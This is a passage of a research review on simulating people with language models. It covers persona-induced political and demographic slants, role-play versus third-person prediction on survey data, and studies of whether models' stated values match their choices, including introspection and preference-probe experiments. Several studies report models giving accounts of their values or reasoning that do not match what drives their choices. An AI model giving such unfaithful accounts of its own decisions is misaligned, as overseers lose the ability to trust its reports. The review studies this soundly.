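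A list of plausible reasons can still misrepresent how common each one is. If 80 of 100 viewers chose the drama for its emotional depth, a list that gives one line each to emotional depth and four rarer reasons has good coverage but makes all five look equally common. This can affect the weights-to-words software, which ranks themes by how many reasons express them. A prompt that pushes the model to spread its reasons out would make those counts more even, and a rare taste could rank the same as a common one.

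The right amount of variety also depends on the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that personas improve predictions of survey answers when people disagree a lot and worsen them when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In that last case, the model's default response may already match the majority, and each added attribute could move the response away from it. If the same holds for reasons, personas would be more useful for a divisive moral dilemma than for a choice that most people make for the same reasons.

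Personas don't guarantee a human amount of variety either. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models to rate how likely something was, 30 times per item, with a different demographic or psychological description each time. The ratings still varied less than people's did and were distributed differently. Rating a likelihood is a narrower task than giving a reason, so the result may not carry over to reasons.

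To find out whether more varied reasons are also better, researchers would have to compare them with the reasons people actually give. Hayati and colleagues leave the comparison with real survey data to future work. Researchers could start with the explanations that annotators of the Community Alignment dataset wrote, which Movva and colleagues used to check their features.

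## Do personas distort the reasons, and is it better to predict people than to speak as one?

A model can invent a varied group of personas that looks little like the public. The size of the mismatch seems to depend partly on how much of each persona the model writes.

### Letting a model write more of each person

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 people per US state from census data and had six open models describe them in increasing detail.

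| Persona | Contents | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Age, sex, race and state, in their real combinations | Nothing |
| Objective table | Adds facts such as income, education and occupation | Which of the listed categories to pick |
| Subjective table | Adds political affiliation, leisure preferences and the like | The entries, in its own words |
| Free description | A written portrait based on the census facts | Everything beyond those facts |

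Models then voted as these people in simulated presidential elections. For 2024, with Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the census personas came closest to the real result. The more of a persona the model had written, the further the vote moved toward the Democrats. With free descriptions, Democrats won every state, even Wyoming, where flipping the result takes a far larger shift in votes than in Pennsylvania.

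Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead, so the direction isn't the same for every model.

Part of the explanation may be that the subjective table includes political affiliation, so a model that fills in "Democrat" has already nearly determined the vote.

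The simulated people's tastes also shifted as the personas included more model-written detail. They became more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*, the humanities over science and engineering, and an expensive green car over a cheap one that was worse for the environment. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare these with, so they couldn't tell which personas were wrong.

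A program that scores the sentiment of words also rated the portraits as more positive and more subjective when the model had written more. The free descriptions often used words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Some increase in subjectivity is inevitable, since a portrait has more room for adjectives than a table of facts, but the increase in positivity is harder to explain. Post-training is a plausible cause, because the base models that Moon and colleagues used could write about a hungry child, but Li and colleagues didn't test base models. They also didn't check whether gloomier portraits would have brought the votes back toward reality.

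### Who the model invents

These personas had a realistic mix of ages and races because those details came from the census. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had the models choose the demographics instead. They supplied 24 yes-or-no answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a matching person, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. They did this for 826 sets of answers with five models, all from 2024 or earlier.

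| Model | Women | White | Progressive | Conservative | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 35% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 37% | 43% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 33% | 0% |

None of the models generated a Muslim or Jewish person, and most of the invented people had jobs requiring a high level of education in large American cities. Otherwise, the models differed widely. From the same answers, GPT-3.5 generated a population of women and the smaller Llama model only men, so correcting for one known slant wouldn't fix every model.

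Amidei and colleagues also describe the invented people as too young, but the evidence for this is weak. The questionnaire answers were simulated, modelled on a real group whose average age was about 19. The invented people were older, averaging 28 to 32.

Amidei and colleagues changed the answers so that each person scored as high as possible on psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed below 1% for the other three models. The researchers know of no research linking high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the two models were treating these identities as pathological.

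Nevertheless, when models answered the questionnaire again as the people they had invented from the unaltered answers, the scores were close to the originals. A persona can therefore fit the answers it was based on even when its age, religion and politics come from somewhere else.

### An outsider's version of a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examines whether models give people believable opinions, which counting the people doesn't show. It compares free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 Americans across 16 identities, such as women, Black men, Generation Z and people with impaired vision.

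For each identity, some participants were members of the group and wrote as themselves, while outsiders wrote as they imagined a member would. The models were instructed to speak from the perspective of, for example, a woman living in America. If a model's answers are closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own words, it has learned how outsiders see the group.

This happened often, though not for every identity. Wang and colleagues asked what it is like to belong to each group and made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures and four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The six measures overlap, so the comparisons aren't independent. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

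In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, focused on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. A blind person might never mention blindness when answering the same question. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which seldom identifies its author's race or disability. When a text does mention "a blind person", someone else may well have written it.

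The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Non-binary participants wrote about using different pronouns and about disputes over who counts as non-binary, while the models' answers mostly repeated how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. When the researchers sorted each answer into one of five categories, such as positions from left to right, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature turned its answers into gibberish before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

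Wang and colleagues ran these models in the summer of 2023, so the numbers are out of date. Their explanation doesn't depend on a model's size, and they expect the problem to last as long as developers train models to predict ordinary online text. Later post-training could have reduced the problem or made the answers even more uniform.

### How this could enter a persona sketch

None of these studies used the persona-sketch prompt, and the drift in votes can't carry over to it directly. Because each side gets five reasons, a model can't favor *The Color Purple* by giving it more supporters. Any slant has to come from who the supporters are and what motivates them.

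In their prompt, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask the model what the choice "reveals about their deeper priorities". A single choice between two films or two actions reveals less about someone than 24 questionnaire answers do, so the model has to make up even more. If it links disapproved traits with particular minorities, it could do the same with disapproved choices. It might, for example, give a minority background to someone who breaks a promise but not to someone who keeps it. The risk is probably lower than in the questionnaire study, which required a gender, a race and a sexual orientation for everyone. The persona-sketch prompt calls only for "background", and its sample answers mention none of these.

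A cheerful slant would do more damage in moral dilemmas than in films. Some people stay late at work because they dread childcare or fear their manager. A model that tends to write about proud, family-minded people might portray both as providers who sacrifice their evenings. Fear and avoidance would then be missing from the list of reasons and from the preference dimensions built from it.

The sketch also gives an outsider's view by design, because the model describes and interprets someone in the third person. If it invents a blind viewer, it could easily give the soundtrack as their reason for choosing a film. The values-grounded prompt has a similar weakness because it asks for a "recognizable value system or background", and the most recognizable backgrounds are the stereotyped ones.

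Short default reasons leave little room for explicit stereotypes. The model may still rely on stereotypes of a group of people when it selects which tastes to list, and a reader would find that harder to notice in a phrase about period detail than in a portrait of a person.

### Predicting an answer and playing the person

All three prompts use the model as an informant, and recent evidence from opinion surveys mostly favors this over role-play. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. They used 13 combinations of country and language, such as Jordan in Arabic and Canada in French.

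The language-only prompt contained just the translated question, which makes it an own-preference task. The other prompts each added one sentence. For Jordan, the user-country prompt began "I am from Jordan", which tells the model where the user is from but doesn't instruct it to act on that. The persona prompt added "Answer as if you are from Jordan", which makes it a stand-in task. The third-person prompt added "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?", which puts the model in the role of an informant.

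Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the spread of answers that people in that country gave. They did the same for the model's answer to the plain question in English. The gain is the plain question's distance minus the prompt's distance. For GPT-5.4, for example, the third-person prompt cut the average distance from 0.343 to 0.270, a gain of 0.073. A negative gain means the prompt moved the model away from people's answers.

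| Model | Language only | User-country | Persona | Third-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Third-person prediction did best for three of the four models and tied with role-play for Claude. For GPT-5.4, it closed about a fifth of the distance, compared with a tenth for role-play. It beat role-play in all 13 combinations of country and language for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Gemini's figures are less reliable because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the third-person questions and 86% of the persona questions.

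The scoring may favor prediction somewhat. Each model gave one answer per question, prompt and country, and one answer can't match a divided population. If 62% of Jordanians say yes, "yes" is 0.38 away from the population's answers and "no" is 0.62 away, so the typical answer scores best. That answer is a sensible reply to a question about "someone from Jordan", but a model playing one particular Jordanian could reasonably play one of the 38%. Over a hundred answers, role-play might match the spread of opinion better than a forecast that always names the majority, but this can't be tested with a single answer.

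Like all the other prompts, the third-person prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option that "best matches your view". A model that followed this instruction would have given its own opinion instead of a forecast, so a prompt without it might have done better.

The gains depended heavily on the topic. They were largest for questions such as the importance of God, and all four models did well on religion. Answers about trust in institutions, fair elections, corruption and democracy were much harder to predict under every framing. With the third-person prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gained a little on average in each of the seven categories, but Qwen moved away from people's answers on trust (−0.022) and on democracy and government (−0.014). GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

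Countries differed in a similar way. Prediction helped a lot for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where people's answers are far from a chatbot's usual ones. For GPT-5.4 the gain was only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Great Britain, and Qwen got worse in both. The models seem to predict broad contrasts between cultures better than finer differences near their own default. American film viewers are more like the American and British cases, so the third-person framing of the three prompts may help less with them than it did on average in the survey. The survey also offered fixed answers, and a model can pick the right one without being able to explain why people chose it.

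### Choosing between two lives

Role-play can come surprisingly close to people's choices when the role is as broad as the question. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) showed Americans pairs of short biographies of fictional people, from childhood to death, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" One biography is about a folk singer who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The study randomly varied each character's income, age at death and details such as stress at work.

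The study had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people, weighted to match the US adult population. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and question, with the instruction "You are an adult American, over 18 years old." It answered either immediately or after reasoning. The human results weren't public yet, so the model couldn't have memorized them.

| Choices compared | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
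| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Another person has their own tastes and sometimes answers carelessly, while GPT-5.4 is more consistent and can choose what most people would choose, so the result doesn't mean that it understands people better than they understand each other.

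Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time and that, without this noise, an average of 20% would prefer the less popular life. Suppose GPT-5.4 always aimed for the majority's favorite. Its correlation with individual people would then be

√0.489 × √0.832 × (1 − 2 × 0.204) = 0.378

Here 0.489 is the correlation between a person's first and second answers to the same pair, and 0.832 is the same correlation for GPT-5.4 when it answers immediately. Their square roots allow for noise in the person's answers and in GPT-5.4's. The last factor allows for the 20.4% who disagree with the majority. The observed correlation was 0.326, or 86% of that maximum, so the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs and guessed in the rest. With reasoning, the estimate is 92%. Both estimates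 have a standard error of about 12 points, so neither rules out perfect identification.

When it answered at once, GPT-5.4 also weighed the parts of a life roughly as people did. To compare values, the researchers worked out how much income would make up for a shorter life or a harder job. The model's immediate answers valued long life 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. After reasoning, it valued long life 126% more than people did and avoiding hardship 75% more. Reasoning improved the prediction of choices but apparently made the trade-offs less like people's. The order of the stories also affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

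In Abdel Haq and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 always chose as an American rather than predicting what Americans would choose, so the study can't show whether third-person prediction would have done better. It does show that role-play can work to some extent, but "an adult American" is hardly a persona, and it contains no invented biography that could distort the choice.

A model can also choose well without giving a good range of reasons. The paper prints four summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning about one pair, and in all four the model prefers a married person with meaningful work and a higher income to the folk singer. Some people would surely rather have spent their lives touring with a band. A model that reliably sides with the majority won't give those people's reasons unless it is asked to, as it is in the informant prompts.

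### Would better personas or other formats help?

The evidence against personas may reflect researchers' use of poor ones. Li and colleagues' own results partly support this, since the personas with only real census facts did best. Park and colleagues also predicted survey answers better when they used interviews with real people.

But real information doesn't always help. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated their experiment after telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they also included the respondent's ratings of how much they cared about a long life, financial comfort and six similar matters.

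| Information about the person | Correlation, answering at once | Correlation, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adult American only | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Demographics | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| Demographics and attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve. By the researchers' own model, a chooser that knew each person's lasting preference and always followed it would reach a correlation of √0.489, or about 0.70. The information changed many of GPT-5.4's choices but hardly brought them closer to those of the people described. Park and colleagues' interviews likewise didn't help to predict behavior in economic games. Knowing that someone values a long life may not be enough to predict how much income they would give up for one.

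Changing how a prompt conveys identity has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because online text more often connects an author with a name than with a racial label. Answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to what members of those groups had written, with exceptions such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women, and a name can't show that someone has impaired vision. Amidei and colleagues cite *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* as further evidence that small changes in format can substantially affect stereotyping, especially of marginalized groups.

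Asking for fairness did little. Li and colleagues tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality and discouraged stereotypes, and saw no substantial difference between them.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages, and none predicted the answers of people in its home country as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. Jais, the Arabic model, gave answers further from people's when asked to predict them. YandexGPT, the Russian model, gained 0.020 when it played a Russian and only 0.010 when it predicted a Russian's answers, so the advantage of prediction may not extend to small models.

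## Does a model choose by the values it states?

A researcher could ask the values-grounded question about the model's own preferences, having it choose between two actions and name the values behind its choice. In this own-preference task, the researcher has to check the stated values against the model's other choices. A model that ranks truthfulness above creativity in general should mostly choose truthfulness when the two conflict. Yamin and colleagues' medical experiment gives some reason to doubt that models choose by the values they state, since the costs that models stated explained their decisions worse than costs inferred from those decisions.

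### Ranking sixteen values twice

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, obtained two rankings of the same 16 values from each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values should generally take priority when the two conflict. They asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, then ranked the values by how often the model chose each one.

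The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas. Each dilemma puts the model in the role of an AI system facing a hard choice, for instance while monitoring a clinical trial. Labels list the values that support each action. Reporting a lie might be labeled with truthfulness, and letting the lie stand to save a life with protection and care. When a model picks an action, the values that support it are scored with a win and those that support the other action with a loss. Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn these wins and losses into a ranking.

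Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. With n values, and d standing for the difference between a value's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Suppose a model's stated order is truthfulness, privacy, justice, creativity, but the order based on its choices is justice, truthfulness, privacy, creativity. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

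Mahajan and colleagues varied whether a model could answer that the options were equal or that it depends. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in questions about values | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In questions about values and in dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

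The rise in the middle row makes sense, because a model with no settled view on whether privacy or creativity matters more still has to pick one if the prompt forbids neutrality, and that arbitrary pick counts as much as a firm one. When neutral answers were allowed, models gave them to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values. The remaining answers agreed better with what the models did than the forced answers had. This agreement was higher in more capable models (ρ = 0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score), but there was no such relationship when the models had to pick a side.

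But a high correlation can rest on very few answers. A model asked about 240 ordered pairs in five wordings answers 1,200 questions. If 95% of its answers are neutral, only 60 are left for ranking 16 values.

The same problem explains the last row. Some models declined to choose in nearly every dilemma, leaving too few decisions for a stable ranking. A correlation near zero therefore mainly shows that these models have no complete ranking, or at least none that they apply unless forced to choose. It is poor evidence that they act against their values.

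### Giving a model its own ranking

If models depart from their stated values because they don't think of them while choosing, a reminder should help. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by adding each model's stated ranking of values, with a definition of each value, to its standing instructions. They told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher.

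The reminder did not reliably help. A few models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but many did worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. Mahajan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. They suggest that a list of values often can't override a model's existing tendencies and may interfere with its decisions.

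The test may also have misrepresented what the models had said. The ranking came from questions that allowed "it depends", and models often gave that answer, but the instructions then demanded a strict order with no exceptions. A model that had declined to rank privacy against justice could be told always to prefer privacy, a preference it had never stated.

Even if a model followed its stated ranking exactly, the correlation might not be perfect, because actions usually come with several values. If creativity often supported the same action as truthfulness, it would be counted as winning many dilemmas even if it never determined the model's choice. Creativity could then have a high Elo rating even though the model had ranked it last.

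Nair and Wang tried a lighter reminder on *DailyDilemmas*, naming the values behind each action without telling the model to prefer any of them. They then counted how often its decision stayed the same. Post-training made decisions steadier in every model family except Llama 3, and larger models were usually steadier than smaller ones. A steady decision may mean that the model had already taken those values into account, or that it ignored the labels.

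### Reasoning about values before answering

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice comes closer to its stated values when it writes out its reasoning first. For each of 4,941 situations in which someone wants guidance, they asked a model whether the advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. In separate runs, the model gave its advice either at once or after four written steps of reasoning.

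Two other language models then labeled the values in the advice. One identified the values, and the other judged whether the advice encouraged them. The alignment score measures how well these labels match the stated ones, averaged over the three possible labels. A perfect match scores 1. The table covers 500 situations that all four models answered.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
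|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the score in three models and raised it in Gemini. Rakshit and colleagues call reasoning "pseudo-deliberation" when it appeals to values but the resulting action doesn't match them. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it kept security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) more often. The researchers suspect that post-training favors safe and socially acceptable answers.

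Dropping a value can be reasonable, however. In the childcare dilemma, a sensible adviser would consider achievement and might still decide that the promise matters more. The scoring also treats an unmentioned value as neutral. If a model lists five values to encourage and its advice supports two of them well, it loses credit for the other three. This lowers the scores with and without reasoning, so it explains the drop only if reasoning makes advice more selective. That is possible, since weighing values against each other should lead to choosing among them.

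The advice prompts also defined the ten values but didn't include the model's own earlier ratings. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning alone doesn't reliably restore a model's stated position, but it doesn't show whether reasoning about that position would.

Rakshit and colleagues had more success checking the advice afterwards. Their system compared GPT-4o's finished advice with its stated values and rewrote it where they differed. Two rounds of this raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577. Revising the reasoning and then generating new advice raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444.

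Part of the measured gain from rewriting comes from how the rewrites were selected. The system kept a rewrite only if the automatic judge rated it at least as well aligned as the original, and the same kind of judge produced the final scores. Human judges, who provide more independent evidence, saw the stated values and two unlabeled answers. Excluding ties, they chose the rewritten advice over the original in 65% of comparisons. They chose advice based on revised reasoning over advice based on the original reasoning 60% of the time. Both methods seem to help, though rewriting seems to help less than its automatic scores suggest.

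### The same situation, asked in different ways

The values a model states might also depend on the form of the question. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models, each a model with fixed settings. Each configuration rated prewritten responses one at a time, on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It also chose between pairs of those responses, with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing the prewritten ones.

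Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In ten of these, ratings predicted choices well enough to pass all the researchers' checks. Typically, these ten chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. The other seven also tended to choose the higher-rated response, but each failed at least one check, often because it gave too few valid answers.

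Agreement was weaker when the models wrote freely. Chetvergov and colleagues used language models to translate the responses into Schwartz's ten values and ranked the values for each way of asking:

| Rankings compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

The first figure has an advantage because the ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses and share their value labels. Free answers need new labels, and the labeling is unreliable. One method assigned no values to 47% of the free answers, while another assigned several values to 96%. Some of the apparent change in values could come from the labeling.

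In one example, about a situation involving divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it preferred a different one in all eight comparisons. Its own answer recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to "regain control". Someone who asked only one of these questions would get the wrong idea of how the model would answer the others.

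Chetvergov and colleagues also gave the configurations a standard psychological questionnaire that describes 40 people with different priorities. The value rankings from the questionnaire had almost no correlation with those from free answers (0.037 across 14 configurations). *GYROval* (2026), another benchmark of values in language models, treats this as virtually no alignment between the two rankings, and notes that the panel excludes proprietary frontier models. Some mismatch is expected because the questionnaire doesn't ask about the same situations.

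The models were far more consistent about particular answers than about values. When a configuration later had to choose between its own free answer and a prewritten one, it strongly preferred its own in all 17 cases with enough data. This preference might reflect stable values, but it could also come from the answer's wording or level of detail.

How much a model argues for a value doesn't reliably show how important that value is to it. Nair and Wang examined why models wrote more specific arguments for values they ranked lower. Qwen2-7B ranked respect and trust above avoiding conflict. When it argued for avoiding conflict with a friend, it added objections based on respect and trust, which made the argument longer and more detailed.

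### Reasons that justify and reasons that cause

A reason justifies a choice if it counts in favor of that choice. It causes the choice if the model would have been less likely to choose the same way had the reason not applied. Suppose a model picks *The Color Purple** over *Meet the Spartans* and cites emotional depth. The film does have emotional depth, so the reason justifies the choice. But if the model would have picked whichever film was listed first, emotional depth did not cause the choice.

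A model's choices can depend on things other than the values it states. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, the order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. The most biased configuration picked the first option about 66% of the time, even though each response appeared first equally often. No one would name an option's position as a value, so asking a model about its values could fail to reveal this effect.

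The difference matters less in the informant task, where a reason can be true of viewers regardless of what happened inside the model. In the own-preference task, a reason can justify the choice well and still be wrong about why the model made it.

### Testing accounts against known weights

To tell whether a model's account of its choices is accurate, researchers need to know what those choices depend on. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for features like ceiling height and natural light, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

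The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't use common sense to guess them. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. The task is a stand-in for a model making its own choices, because here the model chooses for a character.

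| What the researchers compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These figures are correlations, so at 0.54 the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and at 0.75 they account for about 56%. The trained models came close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, which is about 0.80.

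The further training also raised the correlation between the models' reports and the weights behind their choices for characters they had never trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But common sense could account for some of this agreement. If a model assumes that most people like cheap cereal, it will tend both to choose cheap cereal for Jean Valjean and to report that price mattered.

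Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices might have taught a model to describe the preferences as a side effect, without any connection between the description and the process of choosing.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for that connection. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behavior and grounded if it comes from the process that produces the behavior. They repeated the training on open Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-32B, the model Wojtowicz and colleagues use to generate reasons.

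| Qwen3-32B | Correlation of choices with the trained preferences | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model could choose well for a character but explained its choices poorly. Its explanations became accurate only later, although the training never included reports. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became as accurate, and those of the 4B and 8B models tended to contradict their choices.

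A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the timing may depend on which layers store a preference. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later version of Qwen3-32B relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They also trained a 14B model that normally reported badly, and its reports improved markedly when they allowed changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the model to use it with its existing machinery for describing things.

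They then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned the same character's preferences, but only one reported them accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the changes made by training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behavior returned. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

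This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe. It doesn't yet give a way to tell whether a single model's reports are accurate, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. Some accurate models had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose accurate reports come from a process unconnected to the choice.

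### Asking the model about its own values

These experiments asked the models an easier question than a values-grounded prompt would. The models were given the five features, each choice depended on a simple weighted sum, and the models only had to supply numbers. A question about values leaves the model to decide which values are relevant, and words such as "care" can justify many different choices. Nobody has yet trained a model to have known weights for values like honesty or loyalty and compared those weights with its answer to an open question.

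The request for life experience is also a problem, because a model answering as itself has no childhood to report. It could only make one up or repeat a typical human story.

A model's stated values are still worth collecting if researchers treat them as predictions. Suppose a model says it would leave work to look after the children because it values keeping promises. The researcher can present the dilemma again without the promise, and with the options in both orders. If the model still chooses to leave work just as often, the promise was a justification, and something else, perhaps concern for the children, led to the choice.

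## How does an assigned persona change a model's own preferences?

Without an assigned persona, a model answers as the Assistant. Some assigned personas reverse the model's choices, while others barely change them. Much of the difference comes from what the persona's description includes about the choice.

### Choosing tasks as someone else

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model from 2025, choose between two tasks and complete the one it chose. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, includes the instruction, which begins "You will be given two tasks. Choose one and complete it." The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, and harmful requests, such as how to bribe officials. The researchers fitted utilities to the model's choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did with choices between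 states of the world.

They treated the model without a persona as the Assistant. To check this, they added the line "You are a helpful assistant" and measured the utilities of 200 tasks again. The two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975.

They then assigned six personas, each described in a paragraph: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI named Aura that believes it has experiences, and a sadist named Damien Kross, whom they label "evil". The mathematician's favorite tasks included a physics problem about colliding steel balls, while a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends ranked near the bottom. The six rankings' correlations with the Assistant's ranking were all about 0.45 or lower, and the evil persona's was −0.15.

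These shifts are unsurprising, since the descriptions specify which tasks each character loves and hates. It is less clear whether the model simply matches tasks against the description or has an internal measure of how good a task is, which the description changes. Gilg and colleagues used a linear probe to look for such a measure.

### Reading preferences from a model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Gemma's lists have 5,376 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

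predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are activations, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1. A request for a poem that produced activations of 3 and 1 would score 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4, and a harmful request that produced −1 and 2 would score −0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.8. The probe would predict that the model prefers writing the poem.

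Gilg and colleagues found the weights by ridge regression on 4,000 tasks, using activations from around the end of the user's message. They call these weights the preference vector. They tested it on new tasks with Gemma and with Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model. They also trained probes on all but one topic, such as coding or fiction, and tested them on the topic left out.

| Model | Correlation with utilities, new tasks | Correlation with utilities, new topics |
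|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

If a model likes mathematics, a probe could score well just by recognizing mathematical tasks. The researchers therefore fitted another probe to embeddings from a separate text encoder, which represent what a task is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on either model's activations.

They also changed the preferences while keeping the tasks the same, a change that a probe that only recognized topics could not have tracked. When a prompt included "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a finer test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or loathed a particular subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36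 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

### The evil persona's ranking

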